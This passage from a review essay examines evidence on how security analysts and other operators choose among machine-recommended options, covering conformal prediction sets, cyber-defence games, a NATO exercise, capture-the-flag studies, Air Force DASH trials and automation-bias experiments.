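| B | 45% | 35% | 20% | Attack, legitimate macro |
| C | 36% | 33% | 31% | All three |

If the new alert is like the old ones, the score of its true cause is equally likely to land in any of ten positions among the nine old scores. Eight of those positions are at or below the cut-off, which gives the 80% coverage. This holds even if the classifier's probabilities are poor, although a poor classifier generally produces larger sets. The 80% is an average over all alerts, so coverage might be 85% for common alerts and 20% for a rare kind of attack.

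A conformal set also differs from a slate of responses because it lists possible causes, only one of which is true, whereas "isolate" and "reset" can both be reasonable responses to the same alert. Someone still has to choose an action based on those causes, and the set gives limited help. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for a decision maker to use a prediction set is underdefined. For instance, the same high-coverage set, containing both "attack" and "harmless", could appear whether the chance of an attack is 2% or 60%. With the original losses for the finance laptop, before payroll is considered, resetting the password is best at 2% and isolating the machine is best at 60%.

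### Strict sets against lenient sets

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested whether people do better when they may choose an answer outside the set. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories such as bear, clock and truck. The researchers knew the right answers, and a classifier produced conformal sets of varying size. In the strict version, people could choose only from the set, while the lenient version added an "Other" option for any category outside it.

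Unaided people were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%. The strict version gave higher accuracy than the lenient one at every competitive coverage setting. Their accuracy converged only at very low coverage, where the sets were often empty and people could choose freely in both versions.

To explain the difference in accuracy, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compared how often people using the lenient version found the right answer when the set omitted it with how often they got the answer wrong when the set contained it. The second outcome was consistently more common. This comparison is limited because the second count includes people who stayed inside the set and picked the wrong item, which a strict set also permits. A better count would cover only people who left a set that contained the right answer. Still, the difference in accuracy suggests that these participants were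 not good at judging when to leave the set.

The participants were online workers doing a task that needs no training, although the paper calls them "experts". People with real expertise might have better reasons for choosing an option outside the set.

### How a better average can include harm

People who must choose from a strict set will always make a mistake when it omits the right answer. A hypothetical example, starting from the 76% accuracy people achieved without help, shows how average accuracy can still rise.

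| | Cases | Right when unaided | Right with a strict set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set contains the right answer | 95 | 73 | 86 |
| Set omits the right answer | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 76 | 86 |

The strict set raises accuracy by 10 points, but in three cases it forces an error on someone who would have been right without it. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm because it is judged against what the same person would have done on the same case without the system.

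Nobody can observe how the same person would answer the same case both with and without a set, so measuring harm requires an assumption. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez assume that anyone who picks the right answer from a set would also have picked it from any smaller set that still contained it. They call this counterfactual monotonicity. If it holds, a strict set does harm only by leaving out the right answer. A designer can then estimate the harm using only unaided answers, by counting the cases in which the person was right and the set would have omitted that answer. The assumption can't be tested directly, because nobody can see the same case for the first time twice. The experiment supported a weaker version, in which people do better *on average* with smaller sets that contain the right answer, at least when the images were not too easy.

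The 2024 paper on harm gives designers a way to limit how often it happens. It uses conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction that chooses the cut-off by counting a particular kind of error on past cases. Suppose a designer has 199 past cases and wants harm in at most 2% of new ones. The rule adds one to the number of past cases in which the sets would have caused harm, then divides by 200. Three such cases meet the limit, since (3 + 1) ÷ 200 = 2%. If there are four, the designer has to enlarge the sets. Using people's answers from two studies, the researchers found a trade-off between accuracy and harm. Larger sets omit fewer right answers but also narrow the choice less.

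The cap limits how often harm occurs but not how severe it is. In a SOC, leaving "restore from backup" off a strict set during a ransomware attack would count the same as an omission that causes one employee to reset a password needlessly. A designer could weight errors by the damage they cause, but someone would first have to estimate it.

### The number of options

Conformal sets vary in size, and a large one suggests that the classifier is unsure. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested whether sets that vary in size help people more than lists of fixed length. Their preregistered main trial had 450 participants. Each person did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, or deciding what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to.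 Each task had 10 or 20 possible answers. One group had no help, one saw a model's three most likely answers, and one saw conformal sets with about the same coverage as the three-item lists. The sets were lenient, meaning that people could choose an answer outside them, and everyone learned the right answer after each question.

People given conformal sets were more accurate than people given three fixed options on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. They were more accurate than people given no help by 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations. The sets had no consistent effect on speed.

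The conformal sets were also shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 items, so the trial can't fully separate the effect of signalling doubt from the effect of having less to read. The advantage was greatest when the set contained a single item. Much of the benefit therefore came from cases that left people nothing to choose between, which is weak support for offering several options.

In a follow-up on the emotion task with 50 new participants, Cresswell and colleagues used a less efficient procedure that raised the average set size from 2.49 items to 2.77. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, which is consistent with the earlier findings, though the drop is small compared with the margins of error. For a given set size, people did about as well as before, but fewer sets had only one item.

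The model alone scored 67.2% on the emotion task, better than people who chose from its sets. It also did better than people with sets at classifying names, but worse on the photograph task. An organisation that cared only about accuracy would have done better to automate the emotion and name tasks.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, studied much longer lists. They asked 600 people to label 16 photographs each, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. The researchers knew the correct label for every photograph. Each group saw either no suggestions, the model's top suggestion, its top ten or a conformal set. The top-one and top-ten displays included the model's confidence scores. Everyone could search for labels that weren't shown.

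On easy photographs, people did no better with conformal sets than with one or ten suggestions, and sometimes did worse. On hard photographs of the kind the model had trained on, people with conformal sets were right 74.2% of the time when the sets averaged 8 labels and 52.8% when they averaged about 51. Length may not explain the whole drop, because the model produces longer sets for images that are harder for it, and those tend to be harder for people too. But people did overlook right answers on the screen. When they answered wrongly on an ordinary photograph, the right answer was among the labels shown 60% of the time with a conformal set and 80% of the time with ten suggestions.

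The researchers also blurred some photographs or covered them with artificial snow or frost, to imitate conditions that weren't in the model's training data. These accuracies are for the hard photographs.

| Altered photographs | No suggestions | Top one | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets averaging 30 labels | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Sets averaging 91 labels | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

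In the second row, people with ten suggestions did far worse than people with none. The right label was among the ten for only a fifth of these photographs, so many people seem to have chosen a wrong label from the list. The conformal sets contained the right label 90% of the time, but people who saw them did no better than people with no help, perhaps because a list of 91 labels is too long to narrow the choice much. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may be better to withhold predictions for such images. Each row covers only ten photographs, so the exact figures could easily change with a different selection.

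Longer lists also seemed to discourage searching. On ordinary photographs, 39% of people with one suggestion took all their answers from the display, compared with 95% of people with ten suggestions and 90% with conformal sets. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since a longer list is more likely to contain whatever someone would have chosen anyway. An operator might likewise be less likely to look beyond a list of three actions than beyond a single recommendation, simply because the list looks more complete.

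People also overestimated how much the displays helped. They offered to pay an average of $1.70 to $1.84 to use the same display again, about twice the extra bonus it had earned them.

### The order of the options

There is much less evidence on the effect of order. Zhang and colleagues put the model's most likely labels first in both the top-ten list and the conformal sets. Of the 26 people with conformal sets who wrote that they trusted the AI, 13 described focusing on the top suggestions. These are self-reports, and because the most likely label always came first, they don't show whether people habitually took the first item or sensibly preferred the most likely one.

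Two of the other experiments showed people no ranking. Cresswell and colleagues hid the model's ranking by listing the suggestions in order of their fixed answer numbers, and the wildfire game scattered its options across a map. The gains in those experiments therefore can't come from people taking the option the machine ranked first.

To measure the effect of position, an experimenter would have to show different people the same options in different orders. This effect matters for the formal model because a system trained on past clicks could attribute clicks to an action's appeal when they were due to its place at the top of the list. If "isolate" has always appeared first, the system may overestimate how often analysts would choose it from third place.

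### Trained operators and live attackers

Short sets help people when they contain a good answer, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to a SOC. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found it among both the more accurate and the less accurate halves of their participants, and trained operators, like those participants, have to read and compare options. An analyst with many open tickets may benefit even more than an unhurried volunteer, although none of these experiments tested that.

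The advantage of strict sets is less likely to carry over to a SOC. If a strict set contains the right answer 95% of the time, nobody using it can be right more than 95% of the time. That limit hardly matters to people who score 76% on their own, but an operator who already gets 96% right would do worse. In the two experiments that used strict sets, the machine was better than unaided people, which may not be true in a SOC. A strict set calculated without knowledge of the payroll deadline may also omit the right response when the deadline matters. The formal model behind the wildfire game allows for a person who has information the machine lacks, but the game didn't test this.

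An attacker also undermines the coverage guarantee, which requires new cases to resemble the old ones. An intruder who learns which behaviour causes the classifier to drop the true explanation can repeat it, and a strict set would then exclude the truth each time. The intruder could also trigger odd but harmless events until the sets grow too long to read. Artificial snow makes a photograph harder to read but isn't aimed at particular targets, and the fire in the wildfire game spreads according to fixed odds, so it can't exploit the player's habits. Zhang and colleagues note that deliberate attacks on a model might reverse their findings.

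Another difference is that people given conformal sets in the trial by Cresswell and colleagues saw the right answer after every question, while analysts often get no such feedback. The feedback probably helped the participants learn how far to rely on the sets. They chose from the sets 95%, 92% and 99% of the time on the three tasks, within one percentage point of the stated coverage of 94%, 92% and 98%.

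Tuning the size of a set requires the same information. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez need less data because their monotonicity assumption lets them count a right answer from a set of five as a right answer from every smaller set that contains it. With 120 possible settings, about seven answers are enough to learn something about all of them. But someone still has to mark each answer right or wrong. A SOC could use simulated attacks, where the right answer is known, but the resulting sets might suit only the attacks it simulated.

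## Cyber-defence games, exercises and competitions

Unlike the photographs and the wildfire game, a simulated network has an attacker and a complete record of what that attacker did, so researchers can score a defender's choices exactly, which a SOC manager seldom can. But the simulations are less realistic than SOC work. The attackers are usually simple programs, many of the defenders are students or online workers, and the network may be six circles joined by arrows. Military exercises come closer to testing real operators under real pressure, but most of what the public knows about them comes from the organisations that ran them.

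### The Interactive Defense Game

In *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game*, Du, Prebot and Gonzalez (2024) built a browser game in which a person plays a defender role designed for a program. The scenario comes from CybORG, a simulator for training reinforcement-learning defenders. The screen shows a table of machines, with the latest activity on each and how badly the attacker has compromised it. On each step, the player picks one machine and one of four actions: monitor it, analyse it, remove malicious code, or restore it from a backup. The game then displays the points lost on that step and the running total.

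These actions resemble the responses open to the analyst with the finance laptop, but they aren't a slate, because the same four buttons stay on the screen throughout and no software ranks them. This is level 2 on the ten-level scale of automation, where the computer offers every available action.

The experiment had 120 participants, whose experience the paper doesn't describe. Each played seven episodes of 25 steps against one of two scripted attackers. "Beeline" is programmed with prior knowledge of the network and goes straight to its target, while "Meander" tries to take over every machine on the way. Participants lost more points to Beeline, but they also improved more against it. The researchers left out the simulated office workers that CybORG can add, so no harmless activity appeared on the network. This removed most of triage, because participants never had to decide whether a strange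 event was harmless.

Nobody in the game received help from a machine. Du and colleagues wanted to know whether a model of human memory would defend the network as people do. The model, an instance-based learning agent, stores each past decision with its situation and result. It values an action by averaging the results of similar past decisions, weighted by how likely it is to retrieve each one. Suppose the agent has twice only monitored a server that showed odd activity. It lost 10 points the second time and none the first, and the retrieval probabilities of these memories are 0.7 and 0.3 respectively. Monitoring then has a blended loss of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 points. If restoring the server has a blended loss of 3 points, the agent restores it.

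Simulated defenders of this kind also lost more to Beeline at first and then improved, but they ran for 2,000 episodes, whereas people learned in seven. The paper compares average curves and leaves the prediction of individual decisions for later work.

This matters for slates because a Slate-MDP needs a choice model, and a model of how people learn from their own results is a natural candidate. But the model would have to do more than reproduce average behaviour. To decide whether to leave "monitor" off a slate, a system has to predict what a particular analyst will do in a particular state, and how her choice would change without that option. The game held the display constant, so it has no data on how removing an option changes choices. In an experiment published in 2025, the same group put people in teams with cognitive agents. This is closer to working with a machine, although a teammate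 that makes its own moves raises different problems from a recommender that waits for the analyst to choose.

### A cloud-defence game with forecasts of the attack

*Human-AI Collaboration in Cloud Security* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2025) describes a game in which some players had machine help. Six linked nodes represent weaknesses in a cloud system, such as a virtual machine with unrestricted outbound access, and each node holds some amount of data. In each of 40 rounds, the player picks one node to defend while an attacking program picks one to attack. The attacker gets the node's data only if the player has defended a different node. The program learns by reinforcement. It moves largely at random early on, and by the last ten rounds it mostly uses what it has learned.

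One group of 40 people saw the graph, a table of payoffs and the result of each round. Another group of 40 also saw probabilities on the links of the graph, which estimated where the attack would go next. The estimates came from this formula:

*P*(*s*′ | *s*, *d*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *d*, *k*) × π(*k* | *s*).

Here *d* is the node the player defends, *k* is a node the attacker might choose, and π(*k* | *s*) is the chance that the attacker chooses it in state *s*. The sum covers every choice the attacker could make and weights what would follow from each by how likely that choice is. The forecast could use the attacker's policy because the researchers had built the attacker, an advantage no SOC has.

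The 2025 paper reported that analysts who used the probabilities protected data better. *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026) withdrew most of that claim. It refers to an "original study" and appears to reanalyse the same 80 sessions, so it is more a correction than a replication.

| | Without forecasts | With forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of data protected | 85.3% | 85.9% |
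| Median time for all 40 rounds | 342 seconds | 255 seconds |
| Chose the same node again after a success | 27% | 36% |
| Chose the same node again after a failure | 8% | 13% |

The difference in protection is 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.6 to 1.9. The study could reliably detect only a fairly large effect, so a small benefit remains possible. Aref and colleagues estimate that detecting one would require about 175 people in each group.

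The scoring also leaves little room between a good result and a bad one, because at most one of the six nodes falls in each round and the other five count as protected. If the player and the attacker both picked nodes at random, the attacker would succeed five times in six and take on average a sixth of the data each time, leaving 86.1% protected. That is slightly more than either group managed, so a score of 86% is much less impressive than it sounds. The participants were not necessarily guessing, since the real attacker grew more dangerous as it learned, and random defence would have done worse against it.

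People with forecasts finished sooner, although the researchers did not test that difference, and a few very slow sessions account for much of the gap in the averages. The researchers suggest that the forecasts may have helped people concentrate on the nodes that mattered, or that people may have stopped thinking and followed the numbers. Occasional wrong forecasts would distinguish these explanations, because protection would then fall among people who followed the display uncritically, but the experiment deliberately included none. The median player with forecasts spent a little over six seconds on each round, so these decisions did not resemble an investigation.

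The two papers also describe these players differently. In the first, they are IT security experts. In the second, they are workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, who said they worked in software or IT services. The players chose which of the two listings to accept instead of being assigned at random, so the groups may have differed before the game started.

The firmest result is that people in both groups returned to the same node more often than chance (one time in six) after a successful defence, and less often after a failure. The automated defenders did not show this pattern. Aref and colleagues consider it consistent with prospect theory, in which losses weigh more than equal gains, but note that a simple rule of "stay after a win, move after a loss" would produce the same behaviour. A memory model that gives more weight to recent results would predict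 something similar.

If operators treat recommendations in the same way, the choice model of a slate system has to include recent history. An analyst who halted payroll yesterday by isolating a laptop may be less likely to isolate one today, even if the network is in the same state. In a model that includes only the network state, the analyst's different responses to the same slate would appear random.

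### A forecast is not a slate

An operator who is given only a forecast of the attacker's behaviour must still work out how to respond. Suppose the attacker has a 50% chance of targeting a node that holds 2 units of data and a 20% chance of targeting one that holds 10. Defending the first node saves 1 unit on average and defending the second saves 2, so the less likely target is the better one to defend. A recommender would do this calculation and list the second node first. A player who sees only the forecast has six seconds to do it and may well defend the more likely target instead.

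The results may show a trace of this. The players with forecasts seem to have matched the attacker's pattern of moves more closely than the others did, though Aref and colleagues compared the charts by eye and did not test the difference. The 2025 paper counted this closer match in favour of the forecasts. But matching the attacker's moves is different from protecting the most valuable data, and that protection hardly changed.

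The difference also affects what an experiment can measure. Operators can't accept or reject a forecast the way they can accept or reject "isolate the laptop", and Aref and colleagues say that measures of reliance don't apply to their game. Designers therefore can't use it to learn how often people overrely on recommended actions. The game does suggest that a fairly good picture of the opponent, shown without advice, may not improve decisions much.

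Showing a forecast leaves every node available, so the system can't hide an option from the player as it can with a slate. An analyst who knew the reason for a response's rank, such as the system expecting the intruder to move to the file server, could more easily notice if that expectation was wrong. None of these studies put a forecast and a slate on the same screen.

### Six teams at a NATO exercise

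In *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise*, Blakely, Billings and colleagues (2023) describe a test of a prototype defence agent at Cyber Coalition, a NATO exercise, in Tallinn in 2022. Six teams each had a network that ran on a simulated local power grid. Each team's objectives included stopping the other teams from reaching theirs. Three teams, chosen at random, received the agent. The researchers collected the teams' own reports and measured how long their systems stayed up.

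Random assignment is the main strength of this design, and few exercises use it, but six teams are too few. There are 20 ways to choose three teams from six, so if the agent made no difference, the three teams that had it would still take the top three places by chance one time in 20. They would take the bottom three places equally often. Chance alone would therefore produce one of these two results one time in ten, and no other ranking of the six teams could give stronger evidence of a difference.

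The teams also interfered with one another. If an agent helps one team knock out a rival's grid, the rival's uptime falls, and the agent looks better than if it had only defended. Uptime is also a slightly flawed measure of good responses, because a team that isolates a compromised machine loses uptime, at least for a while, that it would have kept by leaving the machine running.

Blakely and colleagues used the exercise mainly to identify improvements to the agent's automated responses and to how it dealt with operators. That is a reasonable use of a prototype and an early result. The agent was also meant to act autonomously, so the comparison is between teams with and without it, and does not test how people choose among proposals.

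### CyberAlly on a cyber range

A cyber range is a practice network where people can attack and defend without harming real systems. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, use one to illustrate a scheme for dividing SOC work between people and software. Their assistant, CyberAlly, which they call an "AI-Avatar", is a language model adapted to security work and able to look things up in a store of documents and a map of related facts. The team trained it over two years on material that included war games and exercises between attacking and defending teams.

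The framework has five levels of autonomy, from fully manual to fully autonomous. The right level for a task depends on its complexity, its risk and how much trust the decision requires. Software might handle a routine alert alone, while a person would decide on a proposal to shut down a hospital server. As in SecODD, the organisation sets limits in advance, but trust matters much more in this framework.

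Mohsin and colleagues report less work for analysts, greater efficiency and better-founded trust. However, the case study is meant to illustrate the framework, and the people who designed the framework also built the assistant. A comparison with similar teams handling similar incidents without CyberAlly would be needed to show how much of the improvement came from the software. Some of it could have come from practice alone, since people become familiar with a range as they spend time on it.

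Alert fatigue is particularly hard to reproduce in a simulation because participants who know that an exercise is under way expect an attack and look for it. In routine work, analysts expect the next alert to be harmless, which it usually is. The same paper cites a global survey in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them.

Tying autonomy to trust is also a problem because an analyst can trust an assistant for poor reasons, such as its clear writing. If the organisation then gives the assistant more authority, it is relying on the same belief it needs to check. A record of how often analysts accepted wrong proposals and rejected right ones would be a safer basis.

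### Capture the flag: less trust, more delegation

In a capture-the-flag competition, players break into deliberately flawed programs or decode hidden data to find a secret piece of text, the flag, which earns points. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 of the 95 people at a 24-hour university event. Most of the 41 were undergraduates, 17 had never entered such a competition, and three counted as experts. They could talk to CTFriend, an assistant that gave access to several language models, and the researchers analysed the 2,299 messages in its logs. The 17 challenges were new, so the models could not have seen published solutions.

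Many players said beforehand that they planned to collaborate with the assistant. As the event went on, teams handed it larger parts of the work, often a whole challenge. In the surveys, however, players reported trusting the assistant's output less after the event than before. They complained of flawed reasoning, invented details and code that didn't run, and only 44% still planned to use AI for security work.

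Reliance seems to have gone up while trust went down, which illustrates why the two need separate measures. The order of events is less clear, because the surveys came at the start and the finish and the delegation happened in between. Players may have delegated while they still trusted the assistant, then lost that trust when it failed. They were also getting tired and had probably solved the easier challenges first. After fourteen hours, they may have handed over a hard problem because that took the least effort.

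Players can check whether a flag is right by submitting it. This let less experienced players try what Tang and colleagues call "answer shopping", which means repeating much the same request to the assistant in the hope of a better reply. It rarely worked, but it did little harm. The same habit would be much worse in a SOC. An analyst who keeps asking until the assistant recommends leaving an alert alone has no similar way to check that answer, and will learn that it was wrong only if the intruder does something noticeable.

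More experienced players gave the assistant more technical detail and got better results, while some beginners used it to learn what they needed as they played. All the players were volunteers with access to the assistant, so these patterns don't show how well they would have done without it. The tasks were also mostly attack, or at least puzzle-solving. Players asked the assistant questions in a chat and could request several approaches, but the design didn't include a fixed set of options for them to choose from.

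The researchers also ran four autonomous agent programs, each with three different models, on the same challenges. The best of these 12 combinations cost about $96 in fees and scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, which would have put it second in the competition. Tang and colleagues conclude that players' poor prompts and missing context limited the human teams more than the models' reasoning did.

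The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. The agents ran commands and read the results themselves, and the study found that agents with restricted tools stalled early. Better tools could therefore explain part of the agents' lead over people using a chat assistant. The researchers also chose the best of 12 combinations after seeing the scores. Still, the result counts against the assumption that adding a person must help, as did the result of the emotion-labelling task.

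### DASH: ranked options for military operators

The closest example of professional operators being shown a set of recommended actions comes from outside cybersecurity. In 2025 the US Air Force held three two-week events called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software companies wrote tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation, and tested the tools in simulated combat. The tools differed, and the published accounts don't identify them or describe how each one produced its options.

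In the first event, in April, battle managers worked out which actions were possible and permissible against a given object. They went through a scenario with their usual tools and then similar ones with the new software. Their average decision time fell to a seventh, according to an Air Force press article, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025).

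All the crews worked without the tools first, so they had already practised by the time they used them. A better design would have had half of the crews start with the tools. Practice alone is unlikely to have made people seven times faster, but it could easily account for part of the gain.

In July the task was to match weapons and other assets to targets. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* describes software that gave the battle manager a ranked list of options to choose from, effectively a slate, often with reasons for the ranking. One participant said the process took about ten minutes without the software.

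The September event required whole courses of action, such as a route for a bomber together with the refuelling and jamming it would need. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people wrote.

| | April | July | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software produced | Possible actions against an object | Ranked matches of weapons to targets | Complete courses of action |
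| Reported speed | Decisions seven times faster with the tools | Ten plans in about 8 seconds; people wrote three in about 16 minutes | Up to 90% faster; people took about 19 minutes |
| Reported quality | Errors on a par with people's | Errors on a par with people's; about 70% of one tool's options valid | 97% valid for the best tool; 48% for people |
| Which options people chose | No figures | No figures | No figures |

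The figures for July come from different officials and are difficult to reconcile. *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) quotes a general who gave the times in the table, and calculates from them that the machines were 400 times faster per plan. The colonel in charge of the project told DefenseScoop they were sixteen times faster. The two figures may cover different stages. The general also said some of the machines' plans wouldn't have worked, and that the mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The colonel said the error rate was about the same as people's, which is consistent with the general's account if people also make many mistakes.

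Subtle errors are the worst kind for someone choosing from a list. If 70% of a tool's options are valid and errors are independent, the chance that a list of ten contains no bad option is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%. At 97% validity, the rate for the best tool from September, that chance is about 74%, so about one list in four would contain at least one bad option. Good ranking would help by moving bad options down the list. Correlated errors would change these figures, but the Air Force has not published enough to calculate how.

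Checking AI-generated plans also takes time. If a battle manager needed a minute to examine each of ten plans generated in eight seconds, the whole process would take about ten minutes, and most of the advantage over 16 minutes of human planning would be gone. Battle managers could go faster only by checking fewer plans or checking them less carefully. The number of plans can also be much larger. The U.S. Department of War reported that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No one can compare 300 plans, so in practice whoever designed the ranking decides which ones a battle manager considers.

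The comparison of 97% with 48% needs several qualifications, most of which came from the colonel. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), he explained that the organisers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of unfamiliar material and had an hour to solve the problems under pressure. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and rewritten the narrative parts of the briefing so that its software could use them. The 97% is also the best result among several tools, compared with an ordinary result for people. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

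Even if the figures are right, they only compare plans written by software with plans written by people. To tell whether a slate works, one would need to know how good people's choices from the software's list were, and whether they were better than the software's own first choice. The wildfire game allowed that comparison and showed a small gain of about 2%, but the accounts of DASH don't report such a comparison. They also omit how often battle managers took the top option and how often they accepted an invalid one. The Air Force judged whether plans were valid, but the accounts don't give its criteria or say whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine.

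An Air Force lieutenant told Henley that she had begun as a sceptic, that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions", and that she came to trust the software more as a starting point. She is one person quoted in a press article, so she can't represent the other participants, but she describes something the formal model leaves out. In a Slate-MDP, the operator takes an action from the slate or goes elsewhere, whereas she apparently took a plan and repaired it. A security analyst might do the same by accepting "isolate the laptop" but leaving its connection to the payroll server open. A log that records only "accepted" or "rejected" would be inaccurate either way.

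*USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions again in a later trial. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that researchers collected workload data at the most recent DASH, where a Space Force member led a mixed crew. Workload matters because an overloaded operator can't check very much. But workload alone is an ambiguous measure, because a battle manager who accepts the first plan on every list will also have a very light workload.

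## Experiments on what makes people follow or reject advice

Laboratory experiments, unlike the accounts of the Air Force trials, can show how often people accept bad advice, because the researchers decide which advice is wrong. Most of the experiments in this section gave participants one recommendation at a time, so they are better evidence about when people follow advice than about how they choose from a set of recommendations. Most participants were members of the public, but some were doctors, army cadets or people who know cybersecurity.

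### Trust before the decision

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested whether a person's trust in an AI after one decision predicts what they do with its next recommendation. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Sixty members of the public chose between two answers to school science questions, and 20 doctors chose among four diagnoses for invented patients. The simulated AI was right 71% of the time, but half of the public group saw a version that overstated its confidence and was right 64% of the time.

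When a person and the AI initially disagreed, the person switched to the AI's answer more often if the trust rating was higher, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.95. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

Trust is probably a weaker predictor than the correlations suggest. Srinivasan and Thomason calculated them from the average at each trust rating, which removes most of the variation between individual decisions. They also didn't assign trust at random, so people who gave high ratings may have differed in other ways, such as being less sure of their own answers. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk* reports that reliance did not consistently fall when people said they trusted a system less.

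Some of the doctors' errors were also unavoidable. Doctors were right 74% of the time on their own, and the AI's stated confidence, *c*, was accurate. When the two disagreed, the AI was more likely to be right than the doctor only if

0.26 × *c* > 0.74 × (1 − *c*),

which means when *c* was above 74%. The AI's confidence was equally likely to fall anywhere between 50% and 95%. An average doctor who switched only above 74% would therefore reject about 46% of right advice and accept about 26% of wrong advice. The doctors with high trust accepted wrong advice at just that rate. A good doctor should beat this rule, because she knows which cases she finds difficult. Still, the calculation suggests that the doctors' clearest mistake was rejecting so much right advice when their trust was low.

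### Experience with AI and knowledge of it

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person completed ten rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds in each to look at a partly or wholly obscured aircraft. In most rounds, they gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and the instructions described the source as thoroughly tested or still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

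People changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, they did so 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds and 1.7 points more often when the AI had supposedly been thoroughly tested. The rate fell by about 1 point for each additional practice round they had got right.

Horowitz and Kahn's main claim is that people switch to AI advice more often as their background in AI increases, but only up to a point. They measure background with an index that combines quiz answers, familiarity and experience. They estimate that people with the least background switched 20% of the time. The rate rises to 25% as background increases, then falls to 16% for people with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident. In their account, complete beginners distrust AI, people who know a little rely on it too much,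 and people who know a lot rely on it about the right amount.

The fall in switching at the highest scores is less certain than the figures suggest. The published coefficients give 16% only for an index score of 1, but the highest score in the sample was 0.86, where the same curve gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. The curve peaks at a score of about 0.42, although three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31. The unadjusted switching rates peaked earlier, near the average score, and then declined, which is some evidence for the curve's shape, but its upper end depends on relatively few people.

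Like an acceptance rate, the switching rate combines responses to right and wrong advice. If the most and least knowledgeable people switch about equally often, that rate can't show that one group is well calibrated and the other is averse to AI. Separate rates for right and wrong advice could show this, and the design makes it possible to calculate them.

In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who are closer to professional operators than the general public is. Compared with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, the cadets were less prone to automation bias and had better-calibrated trust. Kahn and colleagues think training may be the reason, but say they can't prove it. Another possible explanation is that the cadets had had about two more years to see chatbots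 make mistakes, since they took part in May 2025 and the public results were already out in June 2023. The cadets were also volunteers, fewer than half of the 529 people invited.

The result with the cadets is mildly encouraging for SOCs, because analysts also receive training and work with automated tools. But an analyst may understand language models well and still not know important facts about the task, such as that payroll runs this morning.

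### Displayed confidence and unequal costs

In the doctors' experiment, every wrong answer counted equally, which is why 74% was the break-even point. In alert triage, missing an attack is usually far worse than investigating a harmless event. Suppose it is 10 times as bad. If *p* is the chance of an attack, escalating the alert is worthwhile when 10*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/11, about 9%. An analyst whose console displays "20% likely to be malicious" may therefore feel reassured about an alert she ought to escalate.

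Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, used these costs to compare three displays: a label alone, the detector's raw confidence, and corrected confidence with a recommendation based on costs. They used fixed rules in place of human analysts and took the alerts from UNSW-NB15, a public collection of network traffic in which the right answers are known. They tested two detectors, a simple linear model and a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

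| Display | Simulated analyst escalates at | Missed attacks, linear model | False alarms, linear model | Cost, linear model | Cost, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 | 286,034 |
| Raw confidence | 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 | 282,771 |
| Corrected confidence and costs | 9% | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 | 18,777 |

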